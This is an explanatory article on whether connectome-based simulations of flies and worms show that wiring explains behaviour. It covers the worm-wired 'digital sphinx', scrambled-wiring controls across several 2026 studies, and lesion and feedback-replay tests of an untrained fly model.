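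*The digital sphinx* describes a model with the wiring of a worm and the body of a fly. The fly body is different from Eon's. It has 42 actuators, or simulated motors, that apply turning forces to the six legs, and 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.

For the brain, the team simulated the worm's 302 neurons with graded responses instead of spikes. They set each connection's strength by its synapse count and its sign by the sending neuron's neurotransmitter. These values stayed fixed throughout the experiment.

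A fly's leg sensors have no natural counterparts among a worm's neurons, so the team gave each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons a different random mixture of the 148 readings. The team ignored what the neurons do in a worm, so a neuron that normally detects a chemical could receive information about the angle of a fly's knee. They did not train this part of the interface either.

The team trained only the motor decoder, a network on the output side that compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converts those into commands for the 42 actuators. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that score well. The target was to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. The training ran in a closed loop, so each movement changed the sensor readings and therefore the activity of the worm's neurons.

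After training, the simulated fly walked with joint movements and leg coordination much like those of real flies. Yet a worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has leg motor neurons.

### Why a worm's wiring was good enough

In simplified form, the model updates itself as follows:

$$h_{t+1}=F(h_t,\,R s_t), \qquad u_t=D(h_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the scaled sensor readings at time $t$, and $R$ is the random mixture. The activity of the worm's neurons is $h_t$, and $F$ is the fixed rule, which includes the worm's wiring, that updates this activity. The decoder $D$, the only part that training changes, converts the activity of the motor neurons into the leg commands $u_t$.

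The decoder can succeed only if the motor neurons are in different states whenever the legs need different commands. It doesn't matter which state goes with which command. Suppose a leg should push when it is forward and lift when it is back. If a worm neuron has an activity of 3 when the leg is forward and 7 when it is back, the decoder can learn that 3 means "push" and 7 means "lift". If different wiring reversed the two values, the decoder could learn the reverse rule, and the leg would move the same way.

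Brunton and colleagues compare this to reservoir computing, in which engineers feed a signal into a fixed, often randomly connected network and train only the readout. The network mixes the current input with traces of earlier inputs, producing many patterns for the readout to use. The researchers argue that the worm's connectome serves as this network in the sphinx, and that a random one would work equally well. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, similarly told The Transmitter that even about 300 neurons contain enough varied activity for training to map it onto fly legs.

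Using a fly's connectome instead of a worm's would not solve the problem, because the decoder could still produce most of the movement. Brunton and colleagues warn that training the connection strengths inside the connectome would make the problem worse, since even more of the model could then adapt to produce the target movement.

The sphinx has a different kind of interface from Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon, too, used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon wrote that it set the conversions by hand and used adapted walking controllers. The fly's body could walk without the brain model, whereas the signals that control the sphinx's legs pass through the worm's neurons. But the sphinx's decoder learned what to do with those signals, which shows that a signal can pass through a connectome on its way to the legs without the connectome explaining the movement.

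### What realistic movement can show

Realistic movement is evidence for a brain model only if a wrong model would have been less likely to produce it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change our confidence, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{walks})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{walks})}=\frac{P(\text{walks}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{walks}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

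Suppose we think a brain model is as likely to be right as wrong. If training produces realistic walking with 99 percent of right models and 90 percent of wrong ones, seeing the fly walk should raise our confidence only from 50 to 52 percent. If training succeeded with 1 percent of wrong models instead, the same walk should raise it to 99 percent. The walk is equally realistic in both cases, so watching it more closely won't tell us which case we are in.

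The sphinx proves that at least one wrong model can produce realistic walking. Such walking is nearly worthless as evidence that a model is right only if most other wrong models could produce it too. This is likely because the decoder needs only a sufficiently varied signal related to the position of the legs, but the experiment tested a single network.

### The reviewers' challenges

eLife published the paper with three public reviews. The first reviewer noticed that Brunton and colleagues had asserted that a random network would do equally well but had not tried one. The reviewer asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome or another simple system that changes over time. The reviewer added that much, if not most, of the research on neural models of behavior lacked such controls.

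The paper had not been revised by August 2026, according to eLife, so the claim about random networks remained an untested prediction. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (September 2026) also cites the original March preprint.

Earlier work gives the prediction some indirect support. According to Eon's post, researchers had already used controllers trained by reinforcement learning to make a simulated fly walk and fly, and the sphinx uses the body from that work. So a trained network can control this body without any connectome. An even simpler control for the sphinx would be to connect the 148 sensors directly to the decoder. If the fly still walked, the worm's neurons would be unnecessary for the task.

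The second reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring may have helped. Crawling is rhythmic, like walking, so a worm's circuits may be good at producing rhythms that a decoder can turn into steps. The third reviewer made the related point that biologists think fly walking depends on fairly simple rhythm-generating circuits, and that other circuits adapt the rhythm to each leg. A model that fed a genuine worm rhythm into a trained decoder might therefore have something in common with a fly, and it might be useful to study how the decoder coordinates the legs.

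Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to the legs, whose sensors send a repeating signal as the fly steps. That makes the second reviewer's explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a circuit can receive a rhythm and also strengthen it. Holding the sensor readings constant would help distinguish the two explanations. If the worm's neurons stopped cycling, they had probably been passing on the legs' rhythm.

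Walking may also be unusually easy to imitate. The first reviewer pointed out that nobody had measured how complex the task was, and the third suspected that a worm's connectome would do worse at navigating by sight or keeping track of direction. That suspicion seems right, because walking repeats the same cycle and the sensors continually track where the legs are. To return to a place it can no longer see, a fly has to retain information that its sensors don't currently provide. The sphinx's decoder has no memory, so the network behind it would have to hold that information. A random network might do so briefly, but the task would still be a harder test of the wiring than walking.

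The third reviewer also asked how the team would have known their model was meaningless if they had not built it that way on purpose. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors sensibly, the walk might have looked equally good, and few people would have doubted it.

The second reviewer suggested that a biologically meaningful solution might use only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx uses many. The number of neurons would be an unreliable sign, because a modeler could train a decoder to use fewer without making the brain model more accurate, and real flies often use large groups of descending neurons to control movement.

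Brunton and colleagues recommend building the interface from biological measurements, so that each motor neuron in the model acts on the muscle it controls in the animal. The Janelia fly from November 2026 partly does this by linking its 96 leg muscles to their motor neurons. Minnick and colleagues instead used a fixed, untrained interface, so it cannot adapt to errors in the brain model.

When researchers need a trained interface, they can test the finished model on interventions that were not used in training. For example, they could train a decoder on a fly connectome with all its neurons active, then freeze the decoder and silence the steering neuron DNa02 on one side. If the model's turning changed in the same direction and by about the same amount as a living fly's, that would be evidence for the brain model, because the decoder could not have learned this effect in training. They would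 have to repeat the test with a random network in place of the connectome, since silencing almost any neuron that the decoder relies on could make the simulated fly veer to one side.

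## Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring

The digital sphinx paper predicts that a random network would make the fly walk as well as the worm's connectome did, but it doesn't try one. A scrambled-wiring control tests such predictions. The modeler randomizes the connections, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and repeats the test. If the scrambled network does as well as the original, the score didn't depend on the animal's particular wiring. If the original does better, scrambling destroyed something useful, though the result doesn't show what.

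In 2026, several researchers ran this control on fly connectomes and got conflicting results. In some studies the fly's wiring clearly beat the scrambled wiring, in one its advantage disappeared, and in another the scrambled networks did better. Much of the disagreement comes from what the scramble preserves and how the modeler sets the parameters that the connectome doesn't supply. The studies that examine these choices most closely, by Dhiman, Park and Liu, are all single-author preprints, so it would be good for other groups to repeat them before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

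### A swap on four connections

The most common scramble is degree-preserving rewiring, which keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections the same. Many times over, it picks two connections at random and swaps their targets. If *a* connects to *b* and *c* connects to *d*, then after the swap *a* connects to *d* and *c* connects to *b*. The method rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing connection or connect a neuron to itself.

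Suppose a smell neuron S connects to A, A connects to B, and B connects to a motor neuron M. A visual neuron V also connects to B. We swap the targets of S→A and B→M.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | S→A, A→B, B→M, V→B | S→M, A→B, B→A, V→B |
| Steps from smell to movement | 3 | 1 |
| Steps from vision to movement | 2 | No route |
| Pairs connected in both directions | None | A and B |

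Every neuron still has the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. B, for example, receives two and sends one. But smell now drives the motor neuron directly, and vision can't reach it at all.

Scrambling also moves the strengths of the connections. If S→A had 10 synapses and B→M had 50, and the two connections swap targets but keep their synapse counts, M receives 10 synapses instead of 50. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) describes a scramble that reduces this problem by assigning the original strengths to the rewired connections so that each node's total strength stays close to its original value.

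In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) measured how much connection strengths matter. They turned maps of the connections between regions in 200 adult human brains into fixed networks and trained only a readout. These networks did better than rewired versions. They then kept the original wiring and rearranged only the strengths, using the same rule as in the rewired networks. Rearranging the strengths accounted for 28 to 75 percent of the advantage, depending on the rule. Newborn brain maps had a larger advantage from wiring alone, but an artificial network with mostly local connections and a few long ones did as well or better. Beating a scrambled version therefore shows only that a brain's wiring is better than that scramble, not that it is unusually good.

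### What each scramble keeps

| Scramble | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | The number of neurons and connections | All other structure |
| Weight shuffle | Which neurons connect to which | Which connections are strong |
| Column shuffle | The number and strengths of each neuron's outgoing connections | Their targets, and how many connections each neuron receives |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | The number of connections each neuron sends and receives | Partners, two-way connections, clusters and the lengths of routes |
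| Class-preserving rewiring | The same, plus the number of connections between each pair of cell classes | Partners within those classes |
| Boundary-preserving rewiring | Every connection from a sensory neuron or to a motor neuron | Most of the wiring in between |

Using several scrambles can show which features of the wiring a result depends on. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, another single-author preprint, Therianos (2026) simulated 2,825 neurons from a fly larva's connectome without fitting any properties of single neurons. The ratio of the network's largest single-step amplification to its long-run gain was 1.33 for the connectome, 1.31 on average for 1,000 rewired networks with matching degrees and outgoing strengths, and 2.08 for a random network.

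The spread of activity depended more on the exact wiring. When only a few inputs were active, activity stayed within a fifth of the connectome's neurons, but it reached two thirds of the neurons in the rewired networks and all of them in the random one. Activity also spread less in the connectome than in networks with class-preserving rewiring. A modeler who used only the random network as a control would have attributed both results to the exact wiring, even though the degrees and strengths nearly explain the first.

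### Networks that learned better with a fly's wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller called FlyGM to move a simulated fly. Its connections and synapse counts come from the brain connectome and stay fixed. Training sets the rule by which neurons update their activity, some properties of each neuron, and the input and output interfaces. FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing walking controller, then improved by trial and error.

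The team trained a rewired network, a random graph and an ordinary neural network in the same way. The table shows the error in the fly's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentler turn | Sharper turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM with all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
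| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

FlyGM beat all three alternatives in every condition and learned to imitate faster. However, the main comparison changes both the pattern of connections and their strengths and signs. FlyGM used measured synapse counts and predicted signs, while every connection in the rewired and random networks had the same strength. A version of FlyGM whose connections are also all equal gives a fairer comparison. In the sharper turn, this version led the rewired network by 2.6 degrees, compared with 5.3 for the original FlyGM, so about half of the original lead came from the strengths and signs. The pattern of connections still helped in all four conditions.

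This is evidence that the fly's wiring helps a network learn to walk, not that the network works like a fly. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, for example, and making the same change to the whole-brain model stopped it from reproducing the effect of bitter taste. So FlyGM can apparently walk well even though many of its connections have the wrong sign.

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) excluded measured connection strengths from the comparison by ignoring the synapse counts. They used the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord and trained the strength of each of its 25.6 million connections from a random starting value. Their rewired networks kept every neuron's degrees but less than 0.6 percent of the original connections.

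The first task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. On sums not in the training data, the network with the fly's wiring was right 93 percent of the time on average, and the rewired networks were right 68 percent of the time. In the second task, the network received signals representing two sensations on a fly's legs and had to match them to a sentence giving their order. The fly's wiring scored 71 percent, while 20 rewired networks averaged 47 percent and the best scored 59 percent. If the fly's wiring were no different from the others, it would rank first among the 21 networks about 5 percent of the time.

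Flies did not evolve to do arithmetic, so the advantage presumably comes from some general property of the network. Rewiring changes several properties that could explain it. In the fly, 30 percent of connections are matched by one running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 percent after rewiring. Rewiring also shortened the average route from the leg's sensory neurons to the model's output neurons from 2.55 connections to 1.38. Cho and colleagues suggest testing scrambles that preserve one of these properties at a time.

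### An advantage that came from the starting parameters

In Dhiman's study of flyvis, the fly vision model, the connectome at first looked much better than a random graph at learning to report the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, the connectome's error was 0.514 and the random graph's was 0.698. The connectome also had much lower average activity, which could be a sign of efficiency.

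But both networks had started with parameters trained on the connectome. Dhiman repeated the comparison with the same random starting parameters for both networks, then replaced the random graph with a degree-preserving rewiring. A positive gap below means the connectome had the lower value after five steps.

| Starting parameters | Scramble | Gap in error | Gap in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the connectome | Random graph | 0.184 | 1.206 |
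| Random | Random graph | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Random | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

Dhiman concludes that the fairer start removed the advantage in error and the stricter scramble removed the advantage in activity. But the table suggests that the starting parameters caused nearly all of both advantages, since changing them had already removed 97 percent of the gap in activity.

The study shows convincingly that inherited parameters can create an apparent advantage. It is much weaker evidence that the wiring makes no difference, because the networks trained for only 5 or 10 steps, compared with about 250,000 for the original flyvis models. With random starting parameters, both networks had an error of about 0.52 after five steps. Always answering zero would score 0.5 if the software averaged the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is common, so the networks may not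 have learned anything yet. (Dhiman's formula adds the coordinates instead, in which case the score for always answering zero would be 1.)

Dhiman also left at least two thirds of the connections in place, making 250,000 swaps of two connections each in a network of 1.5 million. Cho and colleagues replaced nearly every connection and trained for much longer, which may be why they found a large difference and Dhiman found none.

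### A shortcut from smell to movement

Scrambling a network's wiring can also give it an ability that the original lacks. Park compressed the fly's brain into 512 groups of neurons plus 1,000 odor-memory cells, and used it to control simulated animals that forage for food by smell. Each population of 512 animals evolved for 600 generations. Animals were selected for successful foraging, and mutations changed the strengths of connections and many other parameters. Park repeated this ten times in each of four environments, which differed in whether a predator chased the animals and whether some of the food was toxic.

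Park's preregistered main measure, fitness averaged over the whole of evolution, did not differ detectably between the connectome and any scramble. Differences emerged late, and at the last check, in generation 550, the connectome scored 0.22 fitness units below the column shuffle and 0.20 below degree-preserving rewiring.

Park traced this to a side effect of the scrambles. In the connectome, only 0.012 percent of the smell neurons' output goes directly to descending neurons, and the typical route has three steps. Both standard scrambles sent about 10.6 percent of that output directly to descending neurons and made every descending group reachable in one step, as in the four-connection example above. For vision, the direct share fell from 38 percent to between 11 and 13 percent.

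The animals with scrambled wiring came to rely on the shortcut. Blocking their sense of smell lowered their fitness by 0.64 to 0.68, compared with only 0.03 for animals with the fly's wiring.

Park then made scrambles that kept every connection leaving a sensory group or entering a descending group, and replaced about nine tenths of the connections in between. Park counted the connectome and a scramble as equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lay entirely within ±0.10 fitness units. Park set that margin after the shortcut's effect was known but before calculating any of these intervals.

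Averaged over the four environments, the connectome was 0.002 ahead of the boundary-preserving version of degree-preserving rewiring, with an interval from −0.026 to +0.045. It was 0.074 behind the boundary-preserving column shuffle, with an interval from −0.096 to +0.002. Both comparisons passed, but the second would have failed with a margin of 0.075. Both also passed when Park repeated the experiment with networks adjusted to match in the spread of their activity as well as its average.

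The result holds only for the average over environments. In the safest environment, the boundary-preserving column shuffle was 0.26 ahead in the original ten repetitions but 0.03 behind in ten more. Over all twenty, it led by 0.10 and the interval extended well outside the margin, so Park does not claim equivalence in each environment.

To test whether the shortcut caused the advantage, Park transplanted it into the connectome. Each swap exchanged the targets of two connections, one from a smell neuron to a non-descending group and the other from a non-smell source to a descending group. In the two environments where Park tried this, fitness rose by 0.44 on average and improved in all ten repetitions. Blocking smell now lowered fitness by 0.99 instead of 0.15. Average fitness also rose with the size of the transplant, from 2.37 with none to 2.54, 2.69, 2.75 and 2.93 as the direct share of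 smell output increased to 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent.

These swaps also disturbed other connections, so Park needed a sham procedure that made similar changes without adding the shortcut. An early sham swapped only interior connections. The full transplant beat it by 0.53, but the transplant had also changed connections at the network's sensory and motor ends, which the sham left unchanged.

A better sham changed those connections too. It exchanged targets among three connections instead of two, so that the smell neuron's connection ended in the interior and an interior neuron's connection went to the descending group. The fitness of animals with this sham was only 0.007 higher than that of animals with the original connectome, while the fitness of animals with the full transplant was 0.60 higher than that of animals with the sham. This is strong evidence that the direct connections from smell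 to movement caused the advantage in Park's simulation.

A real fly might not be better off with the shortcut, because the simulated world rewards quick movement toward a smell and a fly has to do many other things. Cho and colleagues' rewired networks also had shorter routes from sensory input to output, yet they did worse at a task that required remembering the order of two events. Modelers should therefore report how scrambling changes these routes, and preserve them when they want to know whether the wiring in between matters.

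### Three ways to choose the parameters

Even when the wiring is scrambled in the right way, a comparison can be unfair if the modeler has tuned the model to the real wiring. Liu compares three ways of choosing the parameters that a connectome doesn't specify.

With reused tuning, the modeler adjusts the parameters until the real wiring works, then gives the scrambled networks the same values. This shows whether parameters chosen for one wiring suit another. Liu describes reused tuning as current practice. Minnick and colleagues, for instance, kept the whole-brain model's published parameters for both networks. Their simulated fly reached 95 percent of odor sources with the measured wiring and 18 percent after rewiring.

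Separate tuning gives each wiring the parameters that work best for it. This shows which wiring can do better, but those parameters may have values not found in any fly. Liu's third method therefore tunes each wiring separately but allows only values consistent with independent measurements of the animal. This comes closest to answering the biological question, but it is possible only where such measurements exist.

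Reusing parameters tuned for the real wiring can make it look better than scrambled wiring even when the wiring has no effect. Suppose a real network and a scrambled one are equally good, and we run both with the same 200 sets of parameters. Each network does better with some sets than with others, partly by luck. If we keep only the sets with which the real network scores well, its average over those sets will usually be higher than the scrambled network's, because we selected them using only the real network's scores.

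Liu derives the size of this bias for two equally good networks whose scores follow a bell curve:

$$\text{bias}=\sigma(1-\rho)\frac{\phi(\alpha)}{p}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two networks' scores, and $p$ is the share of parameter sets that the modeler keeps. The cutoff $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a score must exceed to be in this share, and $\phi(\alpha)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $\alpha$. If $\sigma$ is 0.10 and $\rho$ is 0.5, keeping the best half of the sets gives the real wiring a false lead of 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth raises the false lead to 0.09. If the two networks always respond to parameters in the same way, $\rho$ is 1 and the false lead disappears.

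The formula applies when the modeler selects parameters by the same score used in the comparison. With a different measure, the bias can be larger, smaller or reversed. To measure the bias directly, Liu labeled one scrambled network "real" and compared it with others scrambled in the same way. The labeled network did better on average in all six kinds of scramble, by about 0.016 in a model of odor learning and by 0.09 or 0.18 in a model of the fly's compass.

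In Flyvis, reusing the original network's parameters ranked altered networks incorrectly. Liu rotated every connection pattern in the model by 180 degrees. With suitable parameters, this mirrored network can detect motion almost as well as the original, with an error about 0.07 higher. Liu compared it with a network that kept the correct connection totals but scrambled the connections' positions, which damages the patterns that detect motion. With reused parameters, the median error was 5.25 for the original, 5.74 for the damaged network and 7.01 for the mirrored one. The mirrored network did worse than always reporting no motion, which scores 5.77, because the decoder was still tuned to signals from the original wiring.

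The mirrored network had a higher error than the damaged one in all 50 versions of flyvis. In the five versions that Liu retrained for 20,000 steps, the gap shrank, but the mirrored network still had the higher error. Dhiman's comparison was flawed for a similar reason. A few more training steps do not make up for starting with another network's parameters.

### A result that changed sign

Liu's model of odor learning contains 5,177 Kenyon cells, the fly's odor-memory cells. It learns to associate 60 odors with reward or punishment, one after another, and is scored on how accurately it remembers these associations at the end. One scramble swapped outputs between Kenyon cells of different subtypes to test whether it matters which output neurons each subtype reaches.

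The real wiring outperformed this scramble by 0.09 with both reused and separate tuning. When Liu limited the parameters to physiologically plausible values, the real wiring did worse than the scramble by 0.09.

The sign of the difference between real and scrambled wiring depends on what share of the cells responding to an odor belong to the α′β′ (alpha-prime beta-prime) subtype. This subtype makes up 17.7 percent of Kenyon cells, but experiments suggest that its cells are the most excitable, so its share of the active cells should be higher. In the model, the real wiring learns worse as that share rises, while the scrambled wiring is hardly affected because it mixes the subtypes' outputs. Tuning the model until it learns therefore favors a low share, which the fly probably doesn't have. Tuning each wiring separately doesn't solve this problem, because it can also produce a low share.

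The result changed sign again in a second run with new parameter sets. The real wiring was ahead of the scrambled wiring by 0.12 with reused tuning, but behind by 0.07 within the plausible range. Only 11 of the new sets were both plausible and good enough for the real wiring to learn, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Recordings from living flies imply that α′β′ cells make up about 44 percent of the active Kenyon cells. When Liu set the share between 34 and 50 percent, the model with the real wiring remembered odors at close to chance. It learned adequately with only 1 of 120 parameter sets, compared with about 30 percent of the sets for the scrambled networks. This doesn't show that the fly's wiring is bad for memory. Living flies do learn odors, so the model must be missing something or measuring the wrong kind of learning. A comparison between wirings is hard to interpret when the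 real wiring can't do in the model what it does in the animal.

### Claims that survived

Two other claims held up under every comparison that Liu could make. The numbers are the real wiring's lead over the scrambled wiring.

| Claim | Reused tuning | Separate tuning | Separate tuning within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs of each Kenyon cell subtype improve memory | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
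| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improve memory | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The compass circuit's wiring lets it remember a heading | +0.72 | More than +0.59 | No suitable measurements |

In the fly's learning center, dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment connect to different places. Mixing up these connections did not improve the model's memory with any of the 200 parameter sets. This makes sense because an animal would learn little if it couldn't tell reward from punishment.

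Some neurons in the fly's compass circuit are connected in a ring. A patch of activity on the ring represents the direction the fly is facing and persists in the dark. In Liu's model of 155 neurons, the real wiring maintained this patch with 42 percent of 400 parameter sets, and fully rewired networks never did. The real wiring also maintained headings better than networks in which Liu had swapped connections only between neighboring neurons, so its advantage isn't explained by scrambling connecting neurons that are too far apart.

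Even this result depends on which parameters the modeler can change. Liu varied six properties of the whole circuit. In other work that Liu cites, researchers trained the sensitivity of each neuron separately. With that many adjustable parameters, a compass circuit with scrambled wiring could also hold a heading, though not as a patch of activity on a ring.

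## Removing parts and cutting feedback: an untrained fly connectome in a body

Minnick and colleagues built a simulated fly that, unlike the digital sphinx, has no trained parts. They used fixed rules to connect the connectome to a body and kept Shiu and colleagues' published settings for its neurons. The fly found 95 percent of odor sources with its measured wiring and 18 percent after rewiring. The team also removed parts of the network, cut off its senses and tried to restore the behavior that each change had abolished. These experiments show more about where the behavior comes from than the 95 percent success rate does.

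The wiring comes from *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), which maps both the brain and nerve cord of one adult female fly. Modelers can therefore follow a signal from a sense organ to a leg's motor neurons in the same animal. But only 18 percent of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, so the map has large gaps.

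Minnick and colleagues did not fit any neuron or synapse settings to their own tests. But the settings are not completely independent of behavior, because Shiu and colleagues had chosen the strength of a synapse by tuning the response to sugar in another fly's brain.

### Fifteen tests with criteria written in advance

Before putting the network in a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew from living flies. For each one, they wrote down beforehand which neurons they would measure and what would count as success. Without criteria set in advance, a modeler could keep changing the input rates and searching the 172,433 simulated cells until something responded.

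A pathway had to meet three conditions to pass. Stimulating it had to raise the target's firing by at least 0.1 spikes per second over an unstimulated control, and by more if the control was active or varied a lot. The effect had to fall by more than half in a rewired twin, a copy of the network with degree-preserving rewiring. The response also had to meet a criterion based on the living animal.

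Seven pathways passed: the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter tastes, two versions of the escape pathway from the eye, two types of steering neuron and a neuron type that triggers grooming. The team had predicted that the bitter test would fail, because the last connections from the bitter pathway to the proboscis motor neuron MN9 are mostly excitatory. The pass is good evidence for the model, since the team clearly hadn't picked this test for being easy.

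The sugar result is much weaker. MN9 fired only 1.9 times per second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times per second, and not at all when they fired 100 times. According to *The cyborg fly*, the corresponding rates in Shiu and colleagues' model were 93 and 67. The paper also ran the same female's connectome with a larger set of detected synapses and got about half the original response, so the result probably depends a lot on how software detects synapses. The model that had lost nearly all of its response still passed because the threshold was only 0.1 spikes per second.

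A criterion fixed in advance can still be wrong. In living flies, the steering neuron DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, which turns the fly toward that side. The criterion required the opposite effect, more leg activity on the stimulated side, and DNa02 met it in the silent network. But in the simulated body, legs with more activity take larger steps, so when the team later stimulated the left DNa02 with the smell neurons silent, the simulated fly turned 269 degrees to the right. The other steering neuron, PFL3, passed by the same criterion, so it is safer to count five clear passes than seven.

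### What the failures reveal

The other eight pathways failed or passed only under special conditions.

| Pathway | Role in living flies | Result in the model | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant fiber to jump motor neuron | Emergency take-off | Works only with an added connection | Missing electrical synapse |
| DNa01 | Steering | Works only with background activity, and only from the left | A silent network has no activity to suppress |
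| DNp09 | Starts forward walking | Reduces leg activity when there is background activity | Unclear |
| MDN | Backward walking | Activates leg motor neurons | The measurement doesn't record direction |
| Sugar neurons on the legs | Extending the proboscis | No response | Very few synapses on the route |
| LC4 alone | Escape | Responds only to stronger input than the test used | Too little input to the giant fiber |
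| LC16 | Retreat | No leg activity | Unclear, but in flies it acts through MDN |
| LC10a | Courtship | Activates the legs, but so does the rewired twin | The effect doesn't depend on the wiring |

A failure is most informative when it points to a specific cause that researchers can test. For the giant fiber, the team tested the missing electrical synapse by adding a connection in its place. They chose the connection's strength by trying several values, so its success shows only that the missing synapse could explain the failure. With the weak random input that the team also used for DNa02, the left DNa01 changed leg activity as expected. DNp09 also began to have an effect, but in the wrong direction, so the network's silence can't fully explain DNp09's failure.

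MDN failed because the team added up the activity of all the motor neurons in each leg, and that total can't distinguish a step forward from a step back. Changing the brain model would not fix this. The team would have to measure the neurons for opposing muscles separately.

The failure of the leg's sugar neurons may be the most useful, because a different study found it too. Flies extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, yet in *The cyborg fly* the leg's sugar neurons never activated MN9 in either the female's connectome or a male's. Missing cells are an unlikely cause, because all of these neurons have outgoing connections in the maps. Their routes to MN9 are longer than those from the mouth, and the excitation is 20 to 500 times weaker per cell. Since living flies do respond, either synapse counts must be a poor guide to the strength of this pathway, or the signal must travel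 by a route the models leave out.

Minnick and colleagues found that every pathway supplying at least 2 percent of an identified neuron's input worked at some level of stimulation, while those supplying 0.03 percent or less failed. They suggest testing this rule in living flies. The exact threshold is uncertain because the only original pathway between those values was the giant fiber's connection to the jump motor neuron, which supplied 0.5 percent and failed.

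### Finding an odor

For the navigation test, the team put the network in NeuroMechFly, the body Eon used. Every 50 milliseconds, the smell at each side of the head and the darkness seen by each eye set the firing of the sensory neurons. The network then ran for 50 milliseconds, and the activity of each leg's motor neurons set the size of that leg's steps. The body's own controller supplied the stepping pattern, and further rules produced turns by shortening the steps on one side.

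Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random input and starting conditions, had 20 seconds to explore each of nine arenas. The arenas contained 32 odor sources in total, most of them behind walls.

| Condition | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk | 2.20 |
| Program that knows where the sources are but stops at walls | 29.00 |

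Lesioning, or removing a part, tests whether the behavior needs that part, while rewiring tests the pattern of connections. The mushroom body is the fly's learning center and here consists of 4,504 odor-memory cells and 104 output neurons. Without it, the flies reached about 11 percent of the sources.

A lesion can also impair behavior just by removing many neurons. The team tested for this in a separate arena with three odor sources behind a wall. All 20 intact flies reached all three sources, and none of the flies without a mushroom body reached any. When the team instead removed 4,608 neurons at random, the same number as in the mushroom body, 17 of 20 flies still reached all three. The flies without a mushroom body walked and avoided the wall about as well as intact flies, so the lesion had mainly removed their approach to the odor.

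### Replaying the same steps without feedback

To test whether the simulated fly reaches many sources just because its typical path passes near them, Minnick and colleagues recorded the step sizes of all six legs during a normal run. They then started the fly facing 30 degrees away from its original direction and replayed the recorded steps instead of using the network's output. The fly reached an average of 2 percent of an arena's sources, while flies with working senses reached 94 percent from the same rotated start. The rotation alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the fly has to keep correcting its path to reach most sources.

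Replay can show that the behavior depends on feedback, but it can't show that the connectome is what uses that feedback. A short program that turns toward the stronger smell would also do badly if someone replayed its steps from a different starting direction.

The test is better at exposing controllers that don't use sensory input. *The cyborg fly* tested a controller that steered through a few of the connectome's descending neurons, with no rule for turning toward odors. It reached 5.0 of 32 sources, more than a random walk or the same controller with rewired neurons, which looked like weak navigation. But replaying its commands from a rotated start reached 4.4, a difference well within chance, so the controller's advantage came from the shape of its path.

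### The network supplies one number

In Minnick and colleagues' fly, a hand-written rule decides which way to turn by comparing the odor on the left and right. The network contributes only the odor's valence, $v$, which measures how attractive or repellent the odor is. To calculate $v$, the team takes the spike count of the 75 mushroom body output neurons that drive approach, subtracts that of the 25 that drive avoidance, and divides by 37.35. The calculation leaves out the other four output neurons. The result can range from −1.5 to 1.5.

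When $v$ is positive, the fly turns toward the odor because the rule multiplies the size of the steps on the stronger-smelling side by

$$1-0.8\,|e|\,v$$

with a minimum of 0.3. The term $|e|$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the difference in odor between the two sides. The rule is very sensitive: a difference of 0.2 percent makes $|e|$ equal 0.76, and 0.4 percent makes it almost 1. When $v$ is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side and the fly turns away.

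At the full value of $|e|$, the valence has the following effects. The last column comes from the arena with three sources.

| Condition | Valence | Step size on the stronger-smelling side | Sources reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 1.41 | 30% | 3.00 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence set to 0.7 | 0.7 | 44% | 3.00 |
| Rewired | 0.11 | 91% | 0.10 |
| Mushroom body removed | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |

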